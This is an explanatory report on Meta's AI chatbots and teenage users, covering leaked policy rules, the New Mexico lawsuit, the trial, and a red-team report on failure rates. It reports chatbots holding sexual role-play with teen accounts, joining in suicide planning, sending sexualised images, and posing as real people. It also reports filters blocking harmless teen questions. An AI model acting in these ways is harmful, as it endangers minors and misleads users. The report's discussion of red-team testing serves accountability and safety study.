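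Meta's written rules and Zuckerberg's reported view both separate explicit conversation from romance and treat younger users more strictly than older ones, but they draw the age line in different places. "Younger teens" must include at least some users aged 13 or over, while the age limit in the published rules protected only children under 13, who were not supposed to be on the platform. The general prohibition that Stone cited would have gone further than Zuckerberg's limit, since it covered every minor. Neither prevented sexual role-play in practice. The Journal's testers were getting it on 13-year-olds' accounts in January 2025, eleven months after Zuckerberg had reportedly ruled it out.

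The conflict over under-18 personas is sharper. In April 2025 Meta still let adult accounts engage in romantic role-play with chatbots that said they were high-school aged. The Journal presented this as something Meta allowed rather than a failure of its filters. Safety staff had also kept lobbying for a ban on personas that impersonated minors, which would have been strange if Zuckerberg's order were already in force. Perhaps he changed his mind, or the managers never turned his view into a rule. The employee may also have misreported him. Any of these explanations makes Meta's later defence that he had directed limits much weaker, because for 14 months one of the two limits apparently made little difference to what adults could do.

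The standards add the most information about romance with minors. No message quoted from 2024 reports a decision by Zuckerberg on it. By August 2025 Meta's written standards allowed it, but Horwitz's list of those who approved the document does not include Zuckerberg. Horwitz's article also did not establish when staff wrote the passages, so they could be older than the February messages or a year newer. Zuckerberg's complaints about caution may have encouraged whoever drafted them. According to a Reuters passage quoted by Common Dreams, two people who worked on the products said he had told managers in 2024 that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. That is general pressure, well short of an instruction to let chatbots romance children.

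### Tests with teenagers' accounts

Both major disclosures so far came from one reporter, but Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, ran a separate test of Meta's chatbots with clinicians from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation. It published the results on 28 August and recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI (Common Sense Media, 2025).

The testers set up accounts with teenage ages, including 14, and talked with both the assistant and AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the separate Meta AI app. The conversations covered subjects including self-harm, eating disorders, drugs, sexual content and hate speech. Some were long enough to show what the assistant remembered from earlier conversations.

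Common Sense Media reported that the system filtered sexual content for teenagers' accounts much better than it had before Meta's fixes, though it still did not always block explicit role-play. It also failed to recognise a tester's description of sexual attention from a teacher, which used little of the language that usually triggers a filter. The assistant kept asking questions and never advised telling a trusted adult. Some AI characters sent sexualised pictures of themselves to the teenage accounts, and role-play about drugs sometimes became sexual.

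The worst results concerned suicide and self-harm. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) reports that when testers' prompts clearly contained such material, only about one in five conversations led to an appropriate crisis response. In one case the chatbot joined in planning a suicide. The assistant stored details of a tester's extreme weight loss and brought them up in later conversations, but left out harmless facts, such as that she liked history lessons. AI characters claimed to be real people with families and schools. The filters also blocked ordinary questions about friendship and growing up.

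Common Sense Media did not publish the number of conversations behind the one-in-five figure, and it was campaigning at the time for Meta to close its companions to minors. AI Incident Database's *Meta AI on Instagram Reportedly Facilitated Suicide and Eating Disorder Roleplay* notes that the evidence comes from structured tests, not from confirmed harm to an identified user. But The Washington Post reviewed the tests and independently corroborated many of the results, according to Torney. The group also reported results that favoured Meta, such as the better sexual filtering, which makes its criticisms more credible. Torney's written testimony to the Senate was less careful than the assessment. It stated that the problem of sexual role-play "has not been fixed", whereas the assessment said it had not been "entirely" fixed and described the progress.

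The teacher conversation is an example of a filter that catches explicit words but misses the meaning behind milder ones. Common Sense Media recommended that Meta replace keyword filters with systems that consider context. Such systems would be slower and more expensive, but they are probably the only way to catch grooming or romance.

### Pressure from the states and the Senate

Attorneys general from 28 states had written to Meta on 27 May, a month after the Journal's article. Their letter, published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play, whether minors could still access it, and whether the company intended to stop this. They gave Meta until 10 June to answer. New Mexico's Raúl Torrez, who was already suing the company, did not sign.

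The leaked rules drew a much larger response. On 15 August, the day after Horwitz's article, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chaired. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), he ordered Meta to preserve its records and to produce every draft and version of the standards by 19 September. He also demanded safety reviews, red-team reports, anything prepared for senior leadership on the risks, and documents showing who had decided to change the rules and when. A full answer would have filled gaps in the public evidence by showing when the romance passages were written and whether the question had ever reached Zuckerberg.

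Four days later, ten senators from both parties, including Hawley, sent Zuckerberg a letter with eleven questions (U.S. Senate, 2025). Among other things, they asked which people or teams had needed to approve the rules for users under 18, and they asked for a commitment that chatbots would not attempt romantic relationships with children. Markey sent a separate letter on 8 September.

Torrez did sign the next joint letter from the states. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general, including those of American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, wrote to 13 AI companies and singled out Meta's rules as the reason. "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," they warned in the letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). They added that conduct that would be unlawful for a human is not excusable just because a machine does it. This states their intent, but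 it is not yet settled law. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Horwitz that the legal questions were still open, but that a company producing troubling material itself is clearly different from letting a user post it.

The attorneys general and senators relied mainly on Horwitz's articles, so their letters are not further evidence of what the chatbots did. The letters mattered because they put pressure on Meta. The Federal Trade Commission added to that pressure in September with an inquiry into companion chatbots.

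### Meta's interim restrictions

On 29 August, 15 days after the leak and one day after Common Sense Media's assessment, Meta announced temporary changes for teenagers. It was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with them and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations, according to CNBC's *Meta changes teen AI chatbot responses as Senate begins probe into ‘romantic’* (2025). The chatbots would direct teenagers to expert help where appropriate. Teenagers would also lose access to most AI characters, keeping only certain ones meant for education and skill development. Meta planned to roll out the changes in English-speaking countries over the following weeks and set no end date. Reuters' *Meta curbs AI flirty chats, self-harm talk with teens* (2025) reported that Stone said the company would adjust them while it developed longer-term measures.

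The restriction on romance was new. Meta's April fix had stopped the assistant at kissing, and Zuckerberg's reported limit in 2024 had concerned only explicit talk. Within about two weeks of the leak, Meta announced that it was training its models to avoid romance with teenagers. Announcing such training is easier than making it work, but the speed of the announcement suggests that Meta could have attempted it earlier and had not decided to.

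The limit to educational characters was an age gate, and probably the more dependable measure for teenagers who had given their real age. In late 2024 Zuckerberg had reportedly agreed to a similar restriction, which would bar registered teenagers from user-made characters, yet Common Sense Media's August 2025 assessment still listed such characters among those teenagers could talk to. Either the earlier restriction had gaps or Meta had not applied it everywhere.

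Common Sense Media retested the assistant on 12 September and still got harmful replies, including a friendly response to a supposed 14-year-old who was misusing laxatives. Meta was only two weeks into a rollout that it had said would take several weeks, so the retest does not prove that the new training had failed. Teenagers could still use the assistant, and parents could not prevent such replies because, as Torney told the Senate four days later, nobody could turn it off.

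## October 2025 to January 2026: how the messages became public

New Mexico could demand chatbot records because discovery in its lawsuit ended later than in the others. Axios' *New Mexico emerges as a hub for kids online safety* (2025) reported on 21 August, a week after the leak of Meta's chatbot rules, that discovery had ended in the large state and federal proceedings in California. In New Mexico it ran until December, with a trial to follow in February. Torrez therefore had several months after the leak to make Meta hand over documents about the scandal.

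Torrez was already describing chatbots as part of the case. In a statement to Axios, he said his lawsuit "describes how Meta's lax policies, algorithms, and AI chatbots" had created the world's largest online marketplace for predators. This overstated the role of chatbots in his complaint, which was about adults who use Facebook and Instagram to reach children. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, the state amended the complaint on 9 January 2024, after Meta had moved the case to federal court and a month before the first known message about Zuckerberg's view of AI companions.

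### The fight over chatbot records

The state filed two motions to get more evidence from Meta. Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reported that, according to the state, the company had refused to hand over all its internal records about chatbots. It had also declined to consent to a subpoena for Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who claimed that the company's lawyers had interfered with internal research on youth safety. Meta's lawyers had answered in emails that the records and Sattizahn's testimony were irrelevant and went beyond an earlier court order.

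In a court filing on 10 October, Meta opposed producing the chatbot records, again arguing that chatbots were irrelevant and outside the scope of the lawsuit. It added that producing the records would be "entirely infeasible" with two months left for discovery and four until the trial, Axios reported.

Meta had a reasonable argument that its chatbots were not relevant to the case. A defendant prepares to answer the complaint, and New Mexico's was about adults who find children through Meta's apps. A chatbot flirting with a teenager involves neither an adult predator nor a recommendation system that connects strangers. If a plaintiff could add any product that had recently been in the news, the defendant would not know what it had to defend.

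The state could reply that its legal claims were broader than the examples in its complaint. Under the Unfair Practices Act, it had to show that Meta misled people about the safety of its products, and AI characters were available inside Instagram and Facebook, the two platforms in the complaint. The safety executives who objected to the chatbots were also responsible for protecting children on those platforms, so Meta's response to them might show how it handled such warnings in general. On the nuisance claim, the state could argue that Biedscheid would have to look at what Meta was offering teenagers now, including products launched since 2023, because a court can order abatement only for continuing or highly probable harm.

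The state probably had the better argument on discovery. A party can generally request material that may lead to usable evidence, even if the judge later keeps that material from the jury. Meta's objection would carry more weight at trial, where a new subject takes up time and can distract jurors from the original claims.

The complaint about time was weaker. Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal had already asked Meta for documents about how it made decisions on its chatbots, including internal communications, by 13 May 2025. Hawley had set a deadline of 19 September for a longer list. Unlike a court order, these letters did not bind Meta, but they gave it good reason to locate the records well before October. Still, four months is a short time for a company that size to search its email, review the results for privileged legal advice and prepare witnesses to discuss them.

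The state won at a hearing on 7 November, though Axios reported that it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce. The messages about Zuckerberg became public 80 days later, which suggests that Meta produced them under this order. But the state had complained that Meta had not "fully" produced its records, which implies that Meta had already handed over some, and the state may have had a few of the messages before the hearing.

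### Meta's requests to limit what jurors heard

On 12 January 2026, Biedscheid denied Meta's requests to dismiss the lawsuit and scheduled the trial for 2 February. Torrez said the ruling would let his office show the jury documents and testimony from more than two years of litigation, KANW reported. Meta's motions in limine would partly determine how much of that material the jurors saw.

Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026), published on 21 January, described what Meta wanted to exclude. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor and practising litigator, told the magazine that some requests seemed "pretty standard and straightforward". These would exclude mentions of previous cases, Meta's wealth and the app for rating people's looks that Zuckerberg made in college. He thought others were "quite aggressive", such as those to bar references to self-harm, state-wide harms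 and chatbots.

Judges weigh what evidence can prove against the risk that it will unfairly turn jurors against one side. Meta's wealth and a website that Zuckerberg made as a student do not show whether the company deceived parents. Excluding chatbots would have a much larger effect, because it would remove a whole product from the trial, along with anything Meta had told the public about that product's safety. The jury had to decide whether statements of that kind were misleading.

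Still, Meta had reason to worry that jurors who learned its written rules had allowed romantic conversation with children might punish it for those rules, whatever they thought of the evidence about predators on Facebook and Instagram. Its request about state-wide harms was also less extreme than it sounds, because the nuisance claim went to the judge alone and he kept most of the evidence for it out of the jury trial.

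Lemley cautioned that it was hard to know, without being closer to the case, whether Meta had specific reasons for the aggressive requests. He was not neutral, having defended Meta in a copyright lawsuit and then dropped it as a client over what he called its "descent into toxic masculinity and neo-Nazi madness". But he also called several of Meta's requests ordinary, so hostility to the company does not seem to explain his view of the others.

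### Parental controls promised, then access paused

Meta was changing what teenagers could do with its chatbots while its lawyers were trying to keep chatbots out of the case. It made several of its announcements close to important court dates.

| Date | In the lawsuit | Meta's announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | Meta opposes producing chatbot records | |
| 14 October 2025 | | Film-style PG-13 limits for teenagers, which also apply to AI chats |
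| 17 October 2025 | | Parental controls for AI characters, due early in 2026 |
| 7 November 2025 | The state wins the dispute over chatbot records | |
| 12 January 2026 | The judge refuses to dismiss the case | |
| 21 January 2026 | Wired reports Meta's motions in limine | |
| 23 January 2026 | | A pause in teenagers' access to AI characters |
| 26 January 2026 | The messages become public | |
| 2 February 2026 | Scheduled start of the trial | |

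In the October announcement, Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, promised that parents would be able to turn off all of a teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters or block particular characters. Parents would also get information about the topics their teenager discussed with the characters and with the Meta AI assistant. Meta planned to introduce these features first on Instagram, in English, in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Until then, parents could see whether a teenager was chatting with AI characters and could limit total time on the app to as little as 15 minutes a day.

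Children's advocates were already sceptical of Meta's announcements that week. Ortutay (2025), in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*, quoted Josh Golin, executive director of the non-profit Fairplay, who had said after the PG-13 announcement that such measures were about "forestalling legislation that Meta doesn't want to see" and reassuring worried parents. Both motives are plausible, but an off switch would still be just as useful to parents. The larger problem was that Meta had promised the switch but not yet released it.

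Parents still did not have the switch on 23 January, when Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters across its apps worldwide. The suspension covered anyone who had given a teenager's birth date, and anyone who claimed to be an adult but whom Meta's age prediction software identified as a probable teenager. Teenagers could still use the assistant.

Meta wrote that teenagers would lose access to the characters "starting in the coming weeks", so some could probably still open them on the day the messages came out. Some coverage left out the delay. Reuters reported the following week that Meta said it had removed the access entirely, and Engadget also wrote as if the pause had begun.

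Meta said it had started building a new version of its AI characters and wanted the promised parental controls to apply to that version. In effect, it did not want to build the controls twice. That is a sensible reason to delay the controls, but it doesn't fully explain why teenagers had to lose access in the meantime, because Meta could have left the old characters running until the new ones were ready.

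In October, Mosseri and Wang had written that teenagers could use only a limited group of characters focused on topics such as education, sports and hobbies, and not on romance. Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, reported that the new version for teenagers would also stick to topics like education, sport and hobbies, so by Meta's own account the permitted topics would hardly change. Perhaps Meta doubted that its existing restriction worked as well as the October announcement implied. It had reason to, because Common Sense Media's tests in August had found that teenagers could still reach user-made characters. Meta may also have decided that even a small risk of another scandal was not worth taking just before a trial.

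The timing makes the lawsuit a plausible motive for the pause. The trial was ten days away, and Meta knew what was in the messages because it had produced them. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, noted that the company disclosed the pause quietly on a Friday, by updating the October blog post, and gave no timeline for the characters' return. The pause could also help Meta in court, because its lawyers could argue that teenagers no longer had access to AI characters and so there was no continuing harm for the judge to stop. Meta's plan to bring the characters back would weaken that argument.

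But other explanations fit the same dates. Meta had promised the controls for early 2026, so it would have had to deliver or postpone them that winter even without a trial. It applied the pause worldwide, while the lawsuit concerned one state. The Federal Trade Commission and several senators were also pressing Meta about chatbots, and OpenAI announced new age checks for ChatGPT at about the same time. Meta may not have known which day the state's filing would become public. The three-day gap is therefore weak evidence that Meta acted because of the messages. It is better evidence that Meta could block teenagers quickly once it decided to, which matters for judging the earlier delays.

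### The filing of 26 January

On the Monday that the messages became public, Biedscheid heard arguments over Meta's request to bar live streaming of the trial. Meta's lawyer Melanie Stambaugh argued that broadcasts would create security threats for employees who testified, both in New Mexico and after they returned home, and would make it harder for Meta to get a fair trial in other cases. James Grayson, the state's chief deputy attorney general, replied that reporters and photographers would reveal the witnesses' names and the evidence anyway. Biedscheid sided with the state, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Judge allows video streaming of Meta trial in Santa Fe*. He said Meta's concerns did not outweigh the public's right to observe, but that he could reconsider if anyone intimidated witnesses.

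It is uncertain whether the state filed the messages in answer to Meta's request to exclude chatbots. The timing and wording are consistent with that. Wired had reported the request only five days earlier, and in the passage Reuters quoted, the state linked the chatbots to a refusal by Meta's leadership to accept safety advice, as a lawyer might do to explain why chatbots belonged in the trial. But Reuters, in the story carried by DZRH News, did not identify the type of filing, and parties submit many kinds of documents in the last week before a trial. The Mashable report reposted by Creative Collaboration described the communications as "unsealed". If that is accurate, the state may have given them to the court earlier, under seal, and 26 January may be only the date they became public.

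If the filing was the state's response to Meta's motion in limine to keep evidence about the chatbots from the jury, that motion helped make the messages public. Such a motion does not by itself keep the opponent's written response, or the documents attached to it, off the public record.

Neither Reuters nor the Albuquerque Journal reported that day how Biedscheid ruled on the chatbot request. His earlier decisions made a complete ban seem unlikely, since he would have had little reason to order Meta to produce chatbot records so late if he thought the subject had no place in the case. Swift and Hughes (2026), in *Section 230 plays differently in parallel Calif., New Mexico social media trials*, also found him much more lenient at trial about evidence of what appeared on the platforms than Carolyn Kuhl, the judge in the parallel Los Angeles trial. That comparison concerned social media content,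 however, and a judge could admit evidence about Instagram posts while excluding evidence about a product that the original case had not covered.

### The first headlines and responses

The first headlines gave different sources for the claim that Zuckerberg had blocked curbs. Reuters cited a "court filing". Aaj TV ran the same Reuters text under the headline *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, which wrongly attributed it to the court. The claim came from one side in the lawsuit, a week before the trial was due to start.

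Reuters was also less careful in its first sentence than in its headline. It cited "internal Meta documents" as the source for Zuckerberg's approval of minors' access, but none of the quoted messages shows him approving it. In its filing, the state blamed the company, "driven by Zuckerberg".

Mashable ran the safest headline, that Meta's safety teams had warned about romantic AI conversations. The messages contain those warnings, so the claim doesn't depend on anyone's account of Zuckerberg's views. The article went further, reporting that Meta's leaders knew the companions could have sexual interactions and launched them without stronger controls. That order of events fits AI Studio but not Meta's own characters, which were already in public testing when staff wrote the messages.

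Reuters, Mashable and Engadget quoted no child-safety groups in these stories. They took the accusation from the state's filing and the reply from Meta. Besides accusing the state of cherry-picking, Meta told Engadget that the pause had "once again reinforced our commitment" to parental controls. Engadget noted that these were the controls Zuckerberg had allegedly rejected.

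## February and March 2026: the chatbot evidence at trial and the verdict

Biedscheid allowed at least some evidence about chatbots, although Meta had asked him to exclude the subject. The only witness known to have presented such evidence to the jury is Damon McCoy, a New York University computer scientist whom the state hired as an expert. He discussed chatbots on 16 February, a week after the opening statements.

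Chatbots took up little of the trial. The jury heard 40 witnesses over six weeks, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Jurors begin deliberations in state's trial against Meta*. Most of the reported testimony concerned predators, addictive design and teenagers' mental health. The state also presented its undercover investigations, which led to the arrest of three suspected predators, according to The Verge's *Meta’s reckoning over kids safety is in the hands of two juries* (2026).

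### Damon McCoy's testimony

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court accepted McCoy as an expert in social media integrity systems, the methods platforms use to prevent abuse, to explain Meta's internal documents to the jury. On 13 February he testified that people inside Meta regarded autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users. Hughes (2026) reported in *Expert stresses Meta products' addictive nature in New Mexico trial* that McCoy told the jury the documents "demonstrate Meta was aware of some of the harmful ...".

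On 16 February he made a similar argument about chatbots. *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reports that he said internal documents showed Meta had released its chatbot features and its short-video product, Reels, without proper testing.

He also took the jury through the results of Meta's own red teaming, in a report dated 6 June 2025, which gave a failure rate for each kind of forbidden material:

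| Category | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

McCoy said that, given how severe some of the conversations were, this was "not something that I would want an under-18 user to be exposed to", according to Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*.

Axios had watched McCoy testify on Courtroom View Network, which broadcasts trials. The network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026) says that it covers only proceedings held in front of the jury. The jurors therefore heard the chatbot testimony, which they might not have if McCoy had given it while the lawyers were arguing about what to admit.

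McCoy was not a neutral witness. He was working for the state, and NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) notes that he had already written a critical study of Instagram's protections for teenagers with Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who also testified for the state. But the failure rates came from Meta's staff. McCoy's sympathies could have affected how he interpreted them, and the interpretation is what Meta disputed.

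### What a failure rate measures

A red team's failure rate is the share of deliberately hostile prompts that drew a forbidden answer. Suppose testers write 500 prompts intended to make a chatbot sexualise a child, and the chatbot gives a forbidden answer to 334 of them. The failure rate is 334 divided by 500, or 66.8%. (The 500 prompts are invented for this example, as are all the numbers of chats below.)

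Suppose teenagers have one million chats with the same chatbot in a month, and somebody makes a similar attempt in 1,000 of them. If the chatbot fails at the same rate, it fails in 668 chats, or about one in 1,500. If teenagers make such attempts in 50,000 chats instead, it fails in 33,400, or about one in 30. The red team's result is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure how often real users make such attempts.

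The share of ordinary chats that go wrong is roughly *p* × *f*, where *p* is the share of chats that contain such an attempt and *f* is the failure rate in those chats. A red team estimates only *f*. A full calculation would also include chats that go wrong without one, such as when a teenager mentions a diet and the chatbot encourages an eating disorder.

Axios' original story said Meta's chatbots broke the company's policies "almost two thirds of the time", and NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* said "up to 67% of the time". The figures do not support the conclusion that two out of three conversations went wrong, though a reader could easily draw it from this wording.

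Even *f* may be different for real teenagers. Professional testers know which approaches tend to work, so an ordinary 15-year-old would probably fail more often on any single attempt, but could try again. If each attempt had a 66.8% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of three would succeed would be 1 − 0.332³, or about 96%. This only roughly illustrates how little a guardrail that fails most of the time does to stop a persistent user, because real attempts are not independent. A chatbot that refuses once may well refuse the same request again.

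The result also depends on what the testers counted as a failure, and it is unclear which rules they used. If they graded replies by the written standards that leaked that August, flirting with a supposed 14-year-old would have passed, and the rates could understate how often replies failed by most parents' standards.

Still, a 66.8% failure rate is very poor for a guardrail against child sexual exploitation, which exists largely to stop users who try to get around it. The result is strong evidence that the tested product was unsafe for minors, but it is little help in estimating how many minors were exposed to that danger.

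### Whether Meta had released the tested product

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, replied to the Axios story on X: "after our red teaming efforts revealed concerns, we did not launch this product". He added that this was why Meta tests products. If he is right, the report describes a success, because testers found a dangerous product and the company did not release it.

McCoy, by contrast, had told the jury that the document showed the outcomes of the product "when it was deployed". His testimony was partly about AI Studio, the tool for making AI characters. Meta had opened it to the American public in July 2024, almost a year before the date of the red-team report.

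Axios revised its story after Stone's statement. The original headline said that Meta largely failed to protect children from AI chatbots, according to Meta's own tests. The new headline was *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). The first treated the results as a finding about Meta's chatbots in general, while the second presented as fact Meta's claim that the product was unreleased, which McCoy's testimony contradicted. NYU's notice kept the original headline.

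Both men could have been sincere. Meta may have tested a new version or feature of AI Studio and then dropped it while the existing tool stayed open. Engineers also use "deployed" for software that runs on a company's servers for staff to test, so the word in a document need not mean that the public had access. Or McCoy may have misread which product the report covered. "This product" in Stone's post could also refer to something narrow, such as one configuration of an already public chatbot.

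McCoy's claim that Meta released chatbots without proper testing fits his reading of the report. If Meta opened AI Studio in July 2024 and the red team measured these failures in June 2025, the testing came too late for users who already had access. On Meta's reading, the report concerned something else, so it doesn't show whether the earlier release was careless.

The evidence does not settle this. McCoy was under oath and had studied the documents, but he had never worked on the product. Stone could ask the people who had, but he was defending his employer on social media and did not name the product. Meta could probably have resolved the matter by naming it and publishing the failure rates for the chatbots it did release. Those rates would be more informative in any case, because an unreleased chatbot may share an underlying model, and therefore some weaknesses, with the public ones, but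 its persona instructions and filters could be quite different.

The disagreement also affects how useful the report was to the state. If the public was already using the product, the state could argue that Meta knew its guardrails usually failed under attack and did not tell parents. If Meta never launched it, no parent could have been misled about its safety, and the report would only help show what Meta knew about the weaknesses of such systems.

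### Zuckerberg, Sinha and Davis before the jury

It is unclear whether the jury saw the messages from early 2024. The state had hundreds of documents in evidence, and news reports of the trial describe only a few. In their trial coverage, neither the Albuquerque Journal nor the Associated Press described any of the messages about Zuckerberg and chatbots.

The jury did see another document in which employees reported a decision that Zuckerberg had not written down himself. In her closing argument on 23 March, the state's lawyer Linda Singer showed an email among senior Meta executives and read out the line "Mark has decided the top priority for the company in 2017 is teens". She used it to argue that Zuckerberg wanted more teenagers on Instagram for longer. The 2024 chatbot messages were also second-hand, but that would not by itself have kept them out of the trial.

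On 4 March the jury in Santa Fe watched a deposition that Zuckerberg had recorded in 2025. He did not testify in person. Previn Warren, one of the state's lawyers, asked Zuckerberg whether users had repeatedly told him that Meta's products were addictive (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). Zuckerberg objected to the word, saying that people sometimes use it colloquially, but accepted that "problematic use" was a well-known problem (Salvatore, 2026, *Zuckerberg Denies 'Addiction' In Testimony Played To NM Jury*). He also conceded that he had once set goals for increasing the time teenagers spent on the platform, but said that Meta had focused on other measures since about 2017.

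Neither Lee nor Salvatore mentions a question about chatbots. This may be because the state won its dispute over chatbot records only in November 2025. Unless its lawyers questioned Zuckerberg at the very end of the year, they probably did not yet have the messages to show him. They could have asked about the Wall Street Journal's account of his decisions if they recorded the deposition after April. As far as the coverage shows, though, the jury never heard Zuckerberg say whether he had refused parental controls for AI.

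The two safety executives who objected to romantic chatbots in January 2024 both testified in the last week of evidence. Antigone Davis appeared on 16 March and gave a personal view of Meta's efforts to help its users, according to Hughes (2026), in *Meta's Antigone Davis draws on personal experience in New Mexico trial testimony*. Ravi Sinha appeared three days later. New Mexico officials had described many of the abuse reports that Meta sends to police as "trash", and he blamed federal reporting law for the excess, as Hughes and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*, reported. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.)

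The published summaries of both appearances cover subjects other than chatbots, and it is unclear whether anyone asked about the January messages. The state's lawyers could have asked Sinha what happened after he objected, and Davis whether the company followed her advice. But they may have decided that questions about chatbots would distract jurors from a case about predators and social media. Courtroom View Network's recording of the full trial would show whether either side raised the subject.

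### Meta's defence that it disclosed the risks

Meta argued that it had disclosed the risks of its platforms, and did not claim they were perfectly safe. In his opening statement, its lawyer Kevin Huff told the jury that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he said, according to Poritz. In closing, he again argued that Meta discloses the risks "everywhere" and listed the tools it had built to keep adults away from minors. He asked why Meta would have built them if it had wanted to help predators.

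Huff also argued that the Unfair Practices Act covers products sold to customers, while Meta's apps are free. The state had identified 42 alleged misstatements, and Huff said there was no evidence that any teenager in New Mexico had seen any of them, The Verge reported. The second objection was substantial, because people rarely choose an app after reading an executive's blog post or testimony to Congress.

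The state answered that Meta's general warnings had concealed what the company specifically knew. Meta told the public that some harmful content gets through, but according to Singer it did not disclose that its algorithm was likely to introduce predators to teenagers. It also withheld internal findings about suicide and self-injury among teenage users. A parent might accept the general risk but act very differently after learning of the specific ones.

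Meta's defence would be even weaker if applied to chatbots. A warning that bad content sometimes gets past the safeguards describes a failure to catch what other people post. A parent who had read every such warning would still not have learned that Meta's own rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. There is no report that the state put this argument to the jury.

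### How the jury reached $375 million

The jury found against Meta on 24 March, after about a day of deliberation. It decided two claims under the Unfair Practices Act, because Biedscheid had removed a third from the draft jury instructions four days earlier, as Newsday (2026) reported. On the first, it found that Meta had made false or misleading statements, and on the second, that Meta had engaged in "unconscionable" practices, which took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. It also found that Meta had acted wilfully.

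To set the penalty, the jurors had to count violations. Under Instruction 16, this meant deciding how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform "because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks", or would not have used it if they had been informed. The jury settled on 37,500 and applied that number to each of the two claims, according to *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability* (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026). At the maximum of $5,000 each, the 75,000 violations came to $375 million.

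The number of violations mattered far more than the amount of each penalty. Meta wanted one penalty for each misleading statement, regardless of the number of users. The state wanted to count each teenage user, 208,700 by its figures, as a violation under both claims.

| Method | Violations | Total at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| The state's: every teenage user, on two claims | 417,400 | About $2.09 billion |
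| The jury's: 37,500 teenagers, on two claims | 75,000 | $375 million |
| Meta's, applied only to the 42 alleged misstatements | 42 | $210,000 |

Singer also offered the jury a lower figure of $1.3 billion, based on an estimate that 21% of teenage users had experienced harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026). Counting 21% of 208,700 users once on each of the two claims would give only about $438 million, so her calculation must have included something else. The $438 million total is not far from the jury's award.

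Huff called the state's user count fake because, by his estimate, New Mexico has only about 143,000 teenagers. James Grayson, the state's chief deputy attorney general, replied that the count came from Meta's own data and that the excess probably reflected children under 13 who had lied about their age. This reply cleverly turned an error in the state's favour into evidence that Meta did not enforce its age limit. But a user may also have several accounts, so the excess does not prove that all the extra users were under 13.

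Prokop (2026), in *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case*, noted that 37,500 is about a quarter of the state's teenagers. The jury did not explain the figure in court. According to Newsday (2026), juror Linda Payton said afterwards that the jurors had compromised on the number of teenagers affected but chose the highest penalty because she thought each child was worth it. The figure is therefore a negotiated estimate of how many teenagers Meta's failure to inform had affected, not a count of children whom predators or chatbots had harmed.

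### What the jury did and did not decide

Instruction 16 concerned users of "the platform" and the risks that Meta had failed to explain to them. It did not require jurors to decide who had made a particular product decision. *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026) reports that the jurors considered public statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Davis and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. They also used a checklist of risks that the state accused Meta of concealing, including Meta's poor enforcement of its ban on users under 13, the amount of content about teenage suicide, and algorithms that favoured sensational or harmful material.

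Chatbots are not among the items Lee named, but his list is incomplete, so the checklist may have mentioned them. Even if it did, the jury could have found that Meta concealed the risks of its chatbots without deciding whether Zuckerberg had blocked a guardrail. Meta could have misled parents about how well its protections worked even if he had approved every one his staff proposed. He could also have refused the parental switch without breaking the Unfair Practices Act, if Meta had told parents plainly that they could not turn the chatbots off.

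After the verdict, Torrez said Meta's executives had ignored their own employees' warnings and had "lied to the public about what they knew", Dinzeo and colleagues reported. The accusation of lying closely matches the claim that the jury decided. The accusation about ignored warnings resembles the one in the January filing, but the jury could find that Meta had misled users without deciding whose advice Zuckerberg had rejected. The jurors awarded the same maximum penalty for every violation, so the total does not show how much weight, if any, they gave to McCoy's chatbot evidence.

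Meta said it disagreed with the verdict and would appeal. The jurors had learned only as they began deliberating that Biedscheid would preside over a second phase.

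## May to December 2026: the judge's order on chatbots and what followed in court

Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury from 4 to 22 May 2026. The state wanted him to change how Facebook and Instagram treat minors in New Mexico. According to *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026), its requests included linking every minor's account to a guardian's, ending infinite scroll, and appointing a monitor to oversee Meta for at least five years. Meta said that no company could meet these demands and that it might have to withdraw its apps from the state. Gioino's long list of the requests doesn't mention chatbots, but Biedscheid restricted chatbots in his judgment of 6 August.

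### Brian Levine's testimony

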